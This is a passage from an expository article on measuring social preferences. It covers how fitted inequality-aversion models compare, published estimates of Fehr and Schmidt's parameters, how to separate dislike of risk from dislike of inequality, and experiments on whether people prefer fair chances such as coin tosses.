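where p is the number of parameters and n the number of responses. Lower is better, and by convention a difference of more than 10 is decisive. The winning formula values option A, when B is the alternative, at

$$U(A) = V_s (x_A - x_B)^{\gamma_1} + V_o (y_A - y_B)^{\gamma_2} - \alpha \max(y_A - x_A, 0)^{\gamma_3} - \beta \max(x_A - y_A, 0)^{\gamma_3}$$

Anyone reusing the formula needs to raise the size of a negative difference to the power and then restore the minus sign. The formula compares each split's payoffs with those of the alternative, so it doesn't give a split a value of its own. With exponents other than 1, it can imply that someone prefers split A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a drawback when applying the self-interested part to a new situation.

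Removing the altruism term worsened the BIC by about 442 points, and merging α and β into a single weight worsened it by about 233. Using one exponent for everything worsened it by about 193, and fixing the weight on one's own payoff at 1 worsened it by about 135.

These differences are less decisive than they look. Stanley and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each person, but their penalty counts each parameter only once, however many people there are. Separating α from β improved the fit by about 242 points before the penalty, which was about 9 points for one parameter. But the separation adds a parameter for each of the 73 people. At ln(120), or about 4.8 points each, the penalty would be about 350 points, and the formula that merges α and β would score better. In data simulated from the winning formula, the procedure ranked that formula first whenever each simulated person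 had played more than 76 games, but a procedure with too small a penalty would also pass this test. The search is better evidence that people differ in several ways than that an analyst should fit seven numbers to each person.

The well-known formulas did poorly. CES ranked 255th, Charness and Rabin's form 268th, Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd, and Ockenfels and Bolton's 454th. However, the version of Charness and Rabin's form in this comparison limited the weight on the other person's payoff to between 0 and 1, so it could not represent envy or spite. Its rank is therefore weak evidence of how the unrestricted form would perform.

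No single formula fitted everybody best either. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two formulas, 37 of the 73 participants were fitted better by the second, which treats payoffs as gains and losses relative to 3, the middle of the range. Even so, using the winning formula for everybody achieved 95% of the improvement over chance that came from using each person's best formula.

### What the weights say

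The nine-to-one weighting of one's own payoff over a stranger's is an average of the ratios of only 30 participants, because it excludes people with negative weights on themselves or the other person. On average, those 30 people gave their own payoff 75.5% of the combined weight, or about 3 to 1. The average ratio is much higher because someone with almost no altruism has an enormous ratio, which pulls the average up.

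The ratio also depends on the amounts at stake. The average exponent was 0.83 for a person's own payoff and 1.34 for the other person's, so large differences in the other's payoff matter more than proportionally. With these exponents, a weight ratio of 9 to 1 when both payoffs differ by one point falls to about 4.4 to 1 when both differ by four points.

Most of the concern for others in this sample appears in β rather than in the altruism weight. Across the 73 participants, the average altruism weight was 0.05, about 1.5 standard errors above zero, while the average β was 0.26 and the average α was 0.02. About 68% of participants had a larger β than α. People gave mostly to those who had less than they did, which Stanley and colleagues describe as conditional altruism. However, participants predicted that others would mind being behind more than being ahead.

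A third of the participants had a negative altruism weight, which Stanley and colleagues read as spite or sadism. In Bruhin and colleagues' study, only 10% of students would pay to reduce another's income. Estimation error may explain part of the gap, because when many true weights lie near zero, noise alone pushes some estimates below zero.

The setting also limits what we can conclude from these numbers. The participants were students who received course credit and played for points, so the weight on their own payoff measures how much they wanted points. They had eight seconds per response, which encourages rules of thumb. They also knew they might meet the same player again, so some apparent altruism may have been an attempt to get better treatment later, and some apparent spite may have been punishment. Payoffs ranged only from 1 to 5, so nobody could lose points.

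### Typical values of α and β

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula from 40 articles. Their average gives more weight to precise estimates. The table compares it with the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999 to match ultimatum game results, and with a study by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann that measured individuals' α and β with ultimatum and dictator games.

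| Estimate | α (behind) | β (ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution, average | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, average | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, weighted average | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, corrected for publication bias | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, median of the raw estimates | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The values of β are fairly close together, while α varies by a factor of ten. Some of this variation comes from the type of task. Nunnari and Pozzi found larger values of α and smaller values of β in strategic games than in individual decisions. This is what one would expect if α also reflects anger at an unfair proposer. An analyst who borrows a published α should take it from a task similar to their own.

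Stanley and colleagues describe their finding that β exceeds α as a reversal of the usual order. They cite an earlier version of *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* that covered only 85 estimates. In the larger version, α exceeded β in just 57 of the 140 cases where a study estimated both, so their result is fairly ordinary, particularly for a task in which nobody can reject an offer.

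Leaving altruism out of the linear two-person formula makes the estimate of α too low and that of β too high for anyone with a positive altruism weight, because concern for the other person looks like a weaker dislike of being behind and a stronger dislike of being ahead. Stanley and colleagues suggest that earlier studies inflated α relative to β partly by leaving out altruism, but in this formula the omission has that effect only for spiteful people, whose altruism weight is negative.

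Bruhin and colleagues also found that all three of their types cared more about the other person's payoff when ahead than when behind. None of the types clearly disliked both kinds of inequality, but this may be specific to students. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which roughly two thirds disliked being ahead as well as being behind.

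Averages such as these are a reasonable starting point for Bayesian estimates of individuals if the analyst allows for a wide spread around them, but they are a poor substitute for the distribution. With the linear formula, a dictator with the average β of 0.33 gives nothing. How much a group gives depends on the share of its members with a β above 0.5, which was 40% in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution.

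### When two motives enter as a product

Some pairs of parameters cannot be separated, however well the analyst varies the payoffs. Gehrke and González Amador (2026), in *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, ran into this problem when they asked 246 parents in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí to divide nine tokens between two of their children. The tokens bought places in up to 15 sessions of a course on artificial intelligence.

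The parents knew that one child had done better on a test, but not which one, so they could not favour a particular child. The better-scoring child started with an advantage, and six scenarios varied how tokens turned into sessions. In some of them, making the children equal meant giving up almost 90% of the sessions the family could have had. Gehrke and González Amador chose the size of the advantage in each scenario by simulation, to make the estimates as precise as possible. After the interview they drew one scenario at random and carried it out, so every choice could take effect.

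If the children receive E₁ and E₂ sessions, the parent's utility in this model is

$$V = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E_1^{\,\phi k} + \tfrac{1}{2}E_2^{\,\phi k}\right)^{1/k}$$

As in the CES formula, a lower k means more aversion to inequality. The parameter φ describes how quickly extra sessions lose value for one child. If φ is below 1, the ninth session is worth less than the first.

The allocations depend only on the product φk. A parent with k = 0.5 and φ = 1 dislikes inequality, while one with k = 1 and φ = 0.5 does not mind it but thinks that extra sessions soon lose their value. Both are indifferent between giving the children 9 and 1 sessions and giving them 4 each. They agree on every other allocation too, so no choice of scenarios can tell them apart.

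Gehrke and González Amador therefore measured φ separately. They asked the parents three times how much they would pay for one more session, each time supposing that the child already had a different number. They then inserted each parent's φ into the formula and looked for the k whose predicted allocations came closest to the six observed ones. The predictions were off by an average of 0.84 tokens out of nine. About 13% of parents cared only about the worse-off child, about 11% maximised total sessions, and the remaining 77% were in between, with a median k of 0.5.

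The payment questions were hypothetical, so φ is the weaker of the two measurements. Setting φ to 1 for every parent barely changed the results, which is reassuring if sessions really did keep their value. The course was designed with self-contained sessions so that they would, and the parents knew this. With a good that quickly loses its value, such as food, setting φ to 1 would make parents look more averse to inequality than they are.

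The parents also gave up nothing of their own, so their allocations measure how they value fairness between two other people, but not how much of their own money they would pay for it.

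## Using lotteries to separate dislike of risk from dislike of inequality

Lotteries show how strong a preference is because people have to weigh a better outcome against the chance of a worse one. They also introduce dislike of risk, which was not a factor in the earlier games and which an analyst can easily mistake for dislike of inequality.

### Building a utility scale from gambles

The standard procedure, shown below for amounts between 0 and 100 coins, rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) proved in 1947.

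1. Fix the end points, for example U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1.
2. Find the sure amount that the person considers exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. If it is 30, then U(30) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. Repeat with the new point as an end point. If 9 for sure equals an even chance of 0 or 30, then U(9) = 0.25. If 61 equals an even chance of 30 or 100, then U(61) = 0.75.
4. Check the scale with a new gamble. An even chance of 9 or 61 has an expected utility of 0.5, so the person should find it equal to 30. An answer of 40 would mean that the scale doesn't fit.

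People find it hard to name such amounts directly, so experimenters often show them a list of choices between a fixed gamble and a sure amount that rises from row to row, and note where they switch to the sure amount. Another version, the *standard gamble*, fixes the sure outcome and varies the odds.

The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences obey four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when we mix both with the same third lottery. The check in step 4 relies on independence, which lets us replace 9 and 61 with the gambles the person finds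 equally good. People who care about fair chances can violate this axiom.

Philosophers read the theorem in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Utility either determines what a person should prefer or is derived from their preferences. Preference inference takes the second reading, so its utilities only summarise choices. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but ratios of differences are meaningful. In the example, going from 0 to 30 coins counts as much as going from 30 to 100 when the person chooses between lotteries. The two gains need not bring equal pleasure, and one person's 0.5 need not be comparable with another's.

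A VNM scale does not necessarily measure self-interest alone either, because the outcomes may include what other people get. Take the inequality-averse person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, for whom (9, 5) is worth 7.4 and (5, 9) is worth 1.8. If Fehr and Schmidt's formula also describes how this person treats risk, they value (9, 5) for certain as much as a lottery with a 74% chance of (10, 10) and a 26% chance of (0, 0). For (5, 9), the equivalent chance of (10, 10) is 18%. These percentages reflect both self-interest and fairness, and an analyst still needs a formula to separate the two. Lottery choices also don't reveal the proportions of altruism and inequity aversion in a linear mixture, because two people whose utilities differ only by a factor of 1.25 make the same choices.

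### How risk aversion imitates inequality aversion

A person is *risk-averse* if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, which in VNM terms means that their utility curve flattens as the amount rises. Most people are risk-averse with their own money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites experiments in which 56 to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13 to 29% were neutral and 6 to 15% sought risk.

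Suppose an analyst asks people what income, if everyone received it, would make a society as good as one where half the people get 0 and half get 100. One respondent cares only about themselves, imagines an equal chance of landing in either half, and answers 20 because they dislike risk. Another is neutral about risk and would value the same gamble at 50 for themselves, but also answers 20 because they dislike inequality. The analyst cannot tell from the answer alone whether a respondent dislikes risk or inequality.

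Asking about a personal gamble as well can separate the two motives. Suppose someone values an even chance of 0 or 100 coins the same as a certain 30, but values a society where half get 0 and half get 100 the same as one where everyone gets 20. The average is 50 coins in both the gamble and the unequal society, so this person gives up 20 coins to avoid the personal risk and 30 coins per head to avoid the unequal society. If they disliked only risk, they would value the unequal society the same as one where everyone gets 30. The extra 10 coins per head suggest that they also dislike inequality itself.

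That reading holds only if the person believes they are equally likely to land in either half. A smooth curve through the answers in the previous section's example gives U(20) of about 0.4, so somebody who expects a 60% chance of being poor would also answer 20, even if they don't care about equality.

It also requires that being poor is equally bad in both questions. Having nothing may be worse among rich neighbours than among people who also have nothing. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, found a strong concern for relative income in choices between hypothetical societies. This concern can also affect the personal gamble, since losing it can leave the person behind everyone else. Some dislike of being behind may already have lowered the first answer to 30, in which case the gap of 10 understates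 the person's total dislike of inequality.

Misjudged probabilities are less of a problem here. Someone who treats a 50% chance as if it were 40% will make the same error in both questions, provided they treat half of a population the same way as a 50% chance.

Finally, the person may be more cautious when other people's incomes are at stake. We can test this by also asking them how good a single coin toss is that gives either everyone 0 or everyone 100. Each individual faces the same risk as in the divided society, but everyone ends up with the same income. If the person answers 30 here and 20 for the divided society, dislike of inequality is the better explanation. If they answer 20 to both, the explanation is caution on behalf of others or a particular fear of everyone being poor at once.

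### Choosing without knowing one's place

People who know that they are rich have a selfish reason to prefer a society that favours the rich. The economist John Harsanyi proposed removing this bias by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's circumstances and tastes. If the observer obeys the VNM axioms, a society of n people is worth

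$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

where Uᵢ is the utility of being person i. In the example, the divided society is worth 0.5, the same as 30 coins for everyone. Harsanyi's observer therefore gives the same answer to both questions, and the only inequality aversion they can have is the part that comes from the curve of U.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will hold. Rawls gave them no probabilities for these positions and concluded that they would protect the worst-off. In Harsanyi's setting, people would make that choice only if they were extremely risk-averse.

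Both devices stop people from favouring their own position, but a wholly selfish person would still choose a fairly equal society from behind the veil, as insurance. Harsanyi accepted this because he thought impartial judgement consists of this insurance motive. The main objection is that a gambler who loses has only their own decision to blame, while the losers in an unequal society are different people from the winners. A person can consistently accept a risk for themselves but refuse to impose the same odds on a population.

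Experiments partly support the objection. Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism*, describe work by Schildberg-Hörisch, whose subjects chose more equal distributions behind a veil than insurance alone would explain. The veil is hard to impose outside the laboratory because people know their place in society. Costa-Font and Cowell therefore asked people in representative English surveys to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild whose position they did not know. They compared the answers with responses to direct questions about giving up income or health for equality. The grandchild lotteries produced higher estimates of inequality aversion, and more risk-averse people were more inequality-averse. The method reduces the influence of respondents' own circumstances but not the influence of their attitude to risk.

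### What the estimates have in common

Economists often describe both kinds of aversion with the same curve,

$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

with a logarithm in place of the fraction when r = 1. If x is a person's own income, r is their *relative risk aversion*. If the curve evaluates everyone's income and we add up the results, r is inequality aversion. A small gain then counts 2ʳ times as much for somebody with half the income.

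In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) measured preferences for risk and inequality by asking people to choose between lotteries and between imagined societies. Median risk aversion, which economists often treat as a measure of inequality aversion, was between 2 and 3. Most respondents were also willing to pay something to live in a more equal society, so dislike of risk was not their only motive. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality.

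The table compares these results with two averages quoted in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024). One comes from Venmans and Groom's survey of students, and the other from a representative survey in Ontario by Hurley and colleagues. The first row shows Holt and Laury's 2002 result for gambles over money, as reported in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*.

| Estimate | What r measures | r | Weight of a small gain for someone with half as much |
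|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury | Risk aversion | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Carlsson and colleagues, median | Risk aversion | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 times |
| Costa-Font and Cowell, averages for income and health | Inequality aversion | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.7 to 2.8 times |
| Venmans and Groom, average | Inequality aversion | 2.9 | 7.5 times |
| Hurley and colleagues, average | Inequality aversion | 3.27 | 9.6 times |

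An r of 2.9 is about what Carlsson and colleagues found for risk alone, although it would suggest strong egalitarianism if compared with Holt and Laury's lower figure. Comparing dislike of risk with dislike of inequality is meaningful only if the same people answer questions about both, with similar stakes. The wording also matters. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* argues that some ways of presenting the trade-off push people towards high values.

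### Gambles with life satisfaction

A survey reported in 2025 asked the same people about both risk and inequality. Of the 300 people in its nationally representative UK sample, 297 gave usable responses. Participants read descriptions of five imagined lives, which they typically rated 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for life satisfaction. They then answered standard gambles about their own lives, such as whether to keep the life rated 6 or risk the one rated 4 for a chance of the one rated 8. Some gambles included death as a possible outcome.

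In the role of policymakers, the participants also chose between a policy that would give everyone the same life and one that would benefit some people and harm others. The researchers told them that the policy would affect them too, but not how.

Every gamble began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time the participant refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then to 1 in 10, and eventually to 1 in a million. The researchers took p, the chance at which the participant would be indifferent, to be midway on a logarithmic scale between the last chance refused and the first accepted. A step down then weighs (1 − p)/p times as much as a step up.

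For gambles between neighbouring lives, leaving out death, the median ratio was 2.2 in personal choices and 6.1 in choices for society. A ratio of 2.2 means refusing odds of 1 in 2 but accepting 1 in 5, and a ratio of 6.1 means refusing 1 in 5 but accepting 1 in 10, so the typical difference is one step in a coarse list of odds. When the researchers averaged each participant's answers before taking medians, the medians were 2.2 for personal choices and 4.0 for society. On this measure, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. The two aversions had a correlation of 0.62.

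The first two percentages are probably somewhat high, because a neutral participant would find the opening gamble exactly as good as the sure outcome, but the scoring counts them as averse if they happen to refuse it. The personal scale also fitted many people poorly. In a check using four additional personal gambles, only 53% of participants reached the usual threshold for a good fit.

People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would exaggerate both aversions. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that Gonzalez and Wu had fitted to other people's choices. For Gonzalez and Wu's median participant, the formula gives a 1 in a million chance the weight of about a 1 in 500 chance. For the median answers, the correction lowers the personal ratio from 2.2 to about 1.5 and the societal ratio from 6.1 to about 2.4. It cannot change which ratio is larger, because it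 treats both kinds of answer alike. The correction is an extrapolation, since nobody had measured these weights for probabilities below 1%.

The size of the inequality penalty depends heavily on this correction. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45. The researchers calculated the equal level of life satisfaction that would be as good as the actual distribution. Using the participants' average utilities, this was 6.99 based on the personal gambles and 6.53 based on the societal ones, so personal risk aversion accounts for half of the 0.92 reduction. Using median utilities, the societal figure was 5.69, a reduction of 1.76. After the correction, the largest reduction was 0.74, and with the values for Gonzalez and Wu's most extreme participant it was 0.36.

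Unlike Carlsson and colleagues, the researchers found no link between inequality aversion and politics. They suggest that questions about life satisfaction are less likely than questions about income to bring to mind people's established economic views. They also found that participants were more careful with other people's lives than with their own, so the extra aversion may be caution rather than a preference for equality.

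### Whether one curve serves for oneself and for another

Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) tested for such caution in *I Choose For You*, using money and a single recipient. In March 2025 they ran an online experiment with 300 adults in the US and kept the 267 who paid attention. They first found the sure amount that each participant considered as good as a gamble when the money was for themselves. The median participant valued a 50% chance of $18.50 at $9.

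Agranov and colleagues then multiplied both amounts by 1.5 and offered them to another person, so the median participant's options became $13.50 for sure and a half chance of $27.75. For each option, participants stated how much money for themselves they would value the same as letting the other person have the option. A participant who values the recipient's gamble below the recipient's sure amount is more cautious for the recipient than for themselves. About 20% of participants chose money for themselves over nearly any payment to the other person, and the researchers analysed the rest separately.

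Among the remaining 211 people with usable answers to the gambles with a 50% chance of winning, 45% were more cautious for the other person than for themselves, 24% were less cautious and 31% were equally cautious. With an 80% chance of winning, the shares were 39%, 28% and 33%. When the choices cost participants nothing, the pattern reversed, and 60% were more cautious for themselves in the gambles with a 50% chance. Removing the selfish participants did not change this reversal.

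Agranov and colleagues trust the costly choices more, partly because those choices better predicted the answers to a held-out question. But that question also asked participants to trade their own money against a gamble for the other person, so the comparison favoured the costly choices.

They also fitted curves of the form x to a power, with an exponent of 0.62 for participants' own money and 0.55 for the recipient's. On these curves, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of about 33 for oneself, or about 28 for the recipient. This difference of about 5 would explain around half of the 10-coin gap in the earlier example without any dislike of inequality.

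The fitted difference may be too large, however, because the model has no altruism weight. For payments around $20, someone who uses the same curve for both people but values the other's utility at 81% of their own would look like someone whose exponent is 0.07 lower. Comparing the recipient's gamble with the recipient's sure amount avoids this problem because a constant weight lowers both values in the same proportion. But the chooser gets nothing from a question whenever the recipient gets paid, so a bigger prize also leaves the chooser further behind, and a growing dislike of that gap would look like caution.

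The choices people make about their own gambles are therefore a reasonable first guess at how they would choose for somebody else, but only about a third of the unselfish participants had the same attitude to risk for themselves and for others. An analyst who wants to measure inequality aversion should also ask people about gambles for another person, and compare those answers with their answers about society.

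## When people want fair chances as well as fair outcomes

Some goods, such as a kidney for transplant or a single ticket, cannot be divided. The person allocating one cannot make the outcome equal, but can still give people equal chances by drawing lots. *Ex ante fairness* is equality of people's chances before the draw, and *ex post fairness* is equality of what they hold afterwards. If a model's fairness formula depends only on final payoffs, calculating its expected utility cannot produce a preference for fair chances.

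### The coin toss that expected utility rules out

The economist Peter Diamond raised the problem as an objection to Harsanyi's impartial observer in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Borah (2019) works through a version with one kidney and two equally deserving patients, Tom and Bob, in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*. Receiving the kidney is worth 1 to either patient, and not receiving it is worth 0. If Tom gets it for certain, an observer with an equal chance of being Tom or Bob has an expected utility of 0.5. If a coin toss decides, each patient's expected utility is 0.5, so the observer's is also 0.5. The observer is therefore indifferent between the two, although many people think the coin toss is the only fair procedure.

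In 1989 Mark Machina gave the same problem to a mother with two children and one indivisible treat. She does not mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Let A and B be the two outcomes, with U(A) at least as high as U(B), and let p be the chance of A. Then

$$p\,U(A) + (1-p)\,U(B) \;\le\; p\,U(A) + (1-p)\,U(A) = U(A)$$

A lottery can therefore never be better than the better of its two outcomes. The proof works for any function U, so adding a fairness term to U does not change this. The proof assumes that getting the treat is the same outcome however the child got it. Some theorists avoid the problem by denying this, but that makes their theory harder to refute with data. Most alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory, also imply that a lottery cannot be better than its best outcome.

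Indifference could explain why the mother tosses the coin, since she loses nothing by it, but it can't explain a similar choice by someone with a stake in the result. In Borah's example, Tom would rather get the kidney than let Bob have it, but he prefers a 90% chance of getting it to a 100% chance, so that Bob has some hope. Because Tom prefers to get the kidney himself, expected utility theory implies that every percentage point of probability he gives away makes him worse off.

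### Extending the fairness formulas to lotteries

The usual fairness formulas assign a value to a split of money that involves no chance. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) examines two ways of extending them to lotteries. An analyst can apply the formula to each possible outcome and average the results, which is expected utility, or average each person's payoffs first and then apply the formula to those averages.

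The person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula values (6, 5) at 5.6 and (5, 9) at 1.8, so they choose (6, 5). Suppose this choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and tails brings (20, 0) whatever they choose. Someone who cares about fair chances might then pick (5, 9), to make up for how badly the other person does on tails.

Under expected utility, the gamble with (6, 5) is worth 8.8 and the gamble with (5, 9) is worth 6.9, so the person still chooses (6, 5). Averaging the payoffs first gives (13, 2.5) and (12.5, 4.5), which are worth 8.8 and 9.3 under the formula, so the person switches to (5, 9). This switch shows a concern for the other person's chances, but it violates the independence axiom because both gambles give the same result on tails.

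Fudenberg and Levine prove that no preference can satisfy both independence and even a very weak form of ex ante fairness, which requires only that a person make at least one switch of this kind. The same is true of the opposite switch, where a person takes more for themselves on heads because they do badly on tails. The formulas of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, Charness and Rabin, and Andreoni and Miller therefore cannot represent ex ante fairness when an analyst extends them by expected utility.

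Averaging payoffs first creates a different problem, because it ignores ex post fairness, which is whether the final outcome is fair. Suppose one coin toss gives both people 10 or both 0, while another gives 10 to one person and 0 to the other. The average payoffs are (5, 5) in both cases, so this method rates the two gambles as equally good. It also models the person as neutral towards risk. Using each person's expected utility instead of their average payoff allows for risk aversion, but still cannot distinguish the two gambles, because each person has the same even chance of 10 in both.

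Fudenberg and Levine's last theorem shows that if you care about ex post fairness, your preferences over your own gambles depend on what the other person gets, whether or not you also care about fair chances. Suppose the other person wins if a coin lands tails, and you would rather win on tails too, so that you both win or both lose. If your preferences over your own gambles did not depend on what the other person gets, you would also prefer to win on tails when the other person wins on heads. You would then prefer that only one of you wins, which contradicts your original preference as long as swapping heads and tails makes no difference.

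Experimental subjects behave as the theorem suggests they would. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) had 158 people in Lima divide a budget between two assets, one paying out in each of two equally likely states. In 50 decisions, a partner received the same amount as the chooser in both states. In another 50 with the same prices, the partner received what the chooser would have got in the other state. Choosers could choose from the same gambles for themselves in both sets, but they chose the completely safe portfolio 51% more often when a gamble would have left one person ahead of the other. An analyst who measures risk aversion in one setting will misjudge it in the other.

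### A separate moral part

Karni and Safra (2002), in *Individual Sense of Justice*, describe a person who ranks procedures for allocating a good separately by self-interest and by moral judgement. The self-interest component of the person's utility is linear in probabilities, as in expected utility. The moral component is *quasi-concave*, which means that a mixture of two procedures is at least as fair as the less fair of the two. For example, giving a kidney to Tom and giving it to Bob may be equally unfair, while tossing a coin between them is fairer than either. If the person's trade-offs between the two components also meet a consistency requirement called the hexagon condition, total utility is the sum of the components.

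For two people and one prize, a simple formula of this type is

$$V = p - k\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where p is the person's own chance of the prize and k is the strength of the moral part. V is highest at p = 1/2 + 1/(2k) if k is above 1, and at p = 1 otherwise. Someone with k = 1.25 chooses a 90% chance for themselves, exactly as Tom does, and someone with k = 5 chooses 60%. This particular curve never leads to an exactly even chance, for the same reason that squared penalties fail to explain exactly even gifts of money. A penalty proportional to the distance from 1/2 would explain even chances but not Tom's choice.

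Separating the two parts for a real person is harder than writing them down. Borah proposes to measure the risk part first and treat the rest as concern for procedure. If one procedure scores 100 points higher than another overall but only 60 points higher on risk alone, the remaining 40 reflect its merit as a procedure. The remainder could also contain other departures from expected utility, so Borah attributes it to fairness only if the person strictly prefers a mixture of equally good procedures, by their own ranking, to any one of them alone. The method also relies on people's answers to questions about lotteries over whose life they would lead, and nobody can carry out such lotteries.

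### Weighting expected payoffs against expected utility

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two ways of extending a formula that Fudenberg and Levine compared:

$$V = \delta\, U(\text{expected payoffs}) + (1-\delta)\,(\text{expected value of } U)$$

Here U is Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fair chances relative to fair outcomes. The model is ordinary expected utility when δ = 0, and the person cares only about average payoffs when δ = 1. Fudenberg and Levine suggest the same combination, and Saito identifies the axioms behind it, including one that keeps independence only for mixtures with outcomes that give everyone the same amount.

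Suppose that a person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6 can keep a prize of 10 or toss a coin for it. Keeping it gives (10, 0), which is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4. Losing it gives (0, 10), which is worth −8. The coin toss has average payoffs of (5, 5), worth 5, and an expected utility of (4 − 8)/2 = −2, so

$$V(\text{toss}) = 5\delta - 2(1-\delta) = 7\delta - 2$$

This exceeds 4 only if δ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. The table shows the same calculation for two other gambles and two values of δ.

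| Choice | U of expected payoffs | Expected U | V if δ = 0.5 | V if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prize | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep a 90% chance, give away 10% | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.13 |
| Toss a coin for the prize | 5 | −2 | 1.5 | 4.65 |
| Toss a coin: both get 10 or both get 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In general, a person with α greater than β tosses the coin if δ is above (1 + α − β)/(α + β). This threshold is below 1 only if β is above 0.5, so the model predicts that people share a chance only if they would also give away half of a divisible sum. Even then, δ must be very high. It would have to exceed about 0.96 for the 10% of people to whom Fehr and Schmidt assigned α = 4 and β = 0.6.

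The model also cannot represent Tom. As the person's own chance rises from 50% to 100%, V changes linearly, so the best choice is always either 50% or 100%. For example, a person with δ = 0.95 prefers a 90% chance to certainty, but prefers a 50% chance to both.

Three questions are enough to estimate Saito's model. Suppose the person considers (10, 15) as good as 6 coins each, and (10, 5) as good as 7 coins each. Then α = (10 − 6)/5 = 0.8 and β = (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6. For the third question, the person names the equal amount that is as good as a coin toss between (10, 15) and (10, 5). Someone who cares only about outcomes answers 6.5, the average of 6 and 7. Someone who cares only about chances answers 10, because each person's average payoff is 10. An answer of 8.25 is halfway between these and gives δ = 0.5.

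### How many people share their chances

Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni (2009), in *Fairness*, tested whether people prefer to decide by coin toss. They paired 92 participants in Munich, and one person in each pair could take €7.50 and leave the other nothing, give each of them €5, or use a fair lottery to pick one of these two options. Of those who decided, 46% took the €7.50, 28% chose the lottery, and about as many chose the even split. In a similar choice between keeping €1 and donating it to the Red Cross, 25% of 60 participants let chance decide.

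To check whether people just like lotteries or choose carelessly, Kircher and colleagues offered 48 other people a choice of €7.50, €5 plus a coffee mug, or a lottery between the two. Only 6% chose the lottery. The people who randomised in the main experiment were also not unusually prone to violating expected utility. About 35% of subjects violated it in the Allais paradox, a standard pair of hypothetical gambles that tests the independence axiom, but only one of the randomisers did. The experiment cannot rule out that some people used the lottery to avoid responsibility rather than to be fair.

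They also put Machina's question to participants as a hypothetical. When a mother had one sweet and two children, about 95% of 56 people chose the coin toss. In a second version, one child liked that colour of sweet and the other preferred a different colour, so giving it to the first child would have done more good. Of the 101 people given this version, 67% still chose the coin toss. The drop suggests that some people in the first version were indifferent, but most were willing to sacrifice something for a fair procedure.

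Saito cites the donation experiment as support for his model, but the main experiment counts against it. In both outcomes of the main experiment, the decider has at least as much as the partner. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is linear over such outcomes, so the lottery's value is halfway between the values of the two outcomes, whatever δ is. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, taking €7.50 is worth 3, the even split is worth 5 and the lottery is worth 4. Changing U would not remove the conflict, because the even split gives both people the same amount, and Saito's axiom requires independence for mixtures with such outcomes. Unless the 28% were indifferent or made mistakes, their choices violate that axiom.

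In *probabilistic dictator games*, the dictator chooses the exact chance that the other person gets the prize. According to Borah, a significant portion of dictators gave away some chance in the experiments of Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) and of Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), and the average gift was about 10%. Feldman and López Vargas report that roughly 30% of people in these two studies gave some chance away. According to Kircher and colleagues, a substantial fraction of subjects in the three-person groups of Karni, Salmon and Sopher (2008) gave up some of their own chance to make the procedure fairer, including between the other two people.

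Feldman and López Vargas argue that the earlier experiments offered too few choices to detect sharing of chances by mostly selfish people, who share a chance only when the other person gains much more than they themselves lose. Each of their 158 subjects made 28 decisions, setting the probabilities of two outcomes, such as (85, 5) and (5, 85), in each. Almost 70% set a probability between 5% and 95% in at least five decisions, and about 60% did so in at least half. On the strictest test, 53% violated expected utility. When the other person's gain was twice the chooser's loss, subjects gave the other person's preferred outcome an average chance of 25%.

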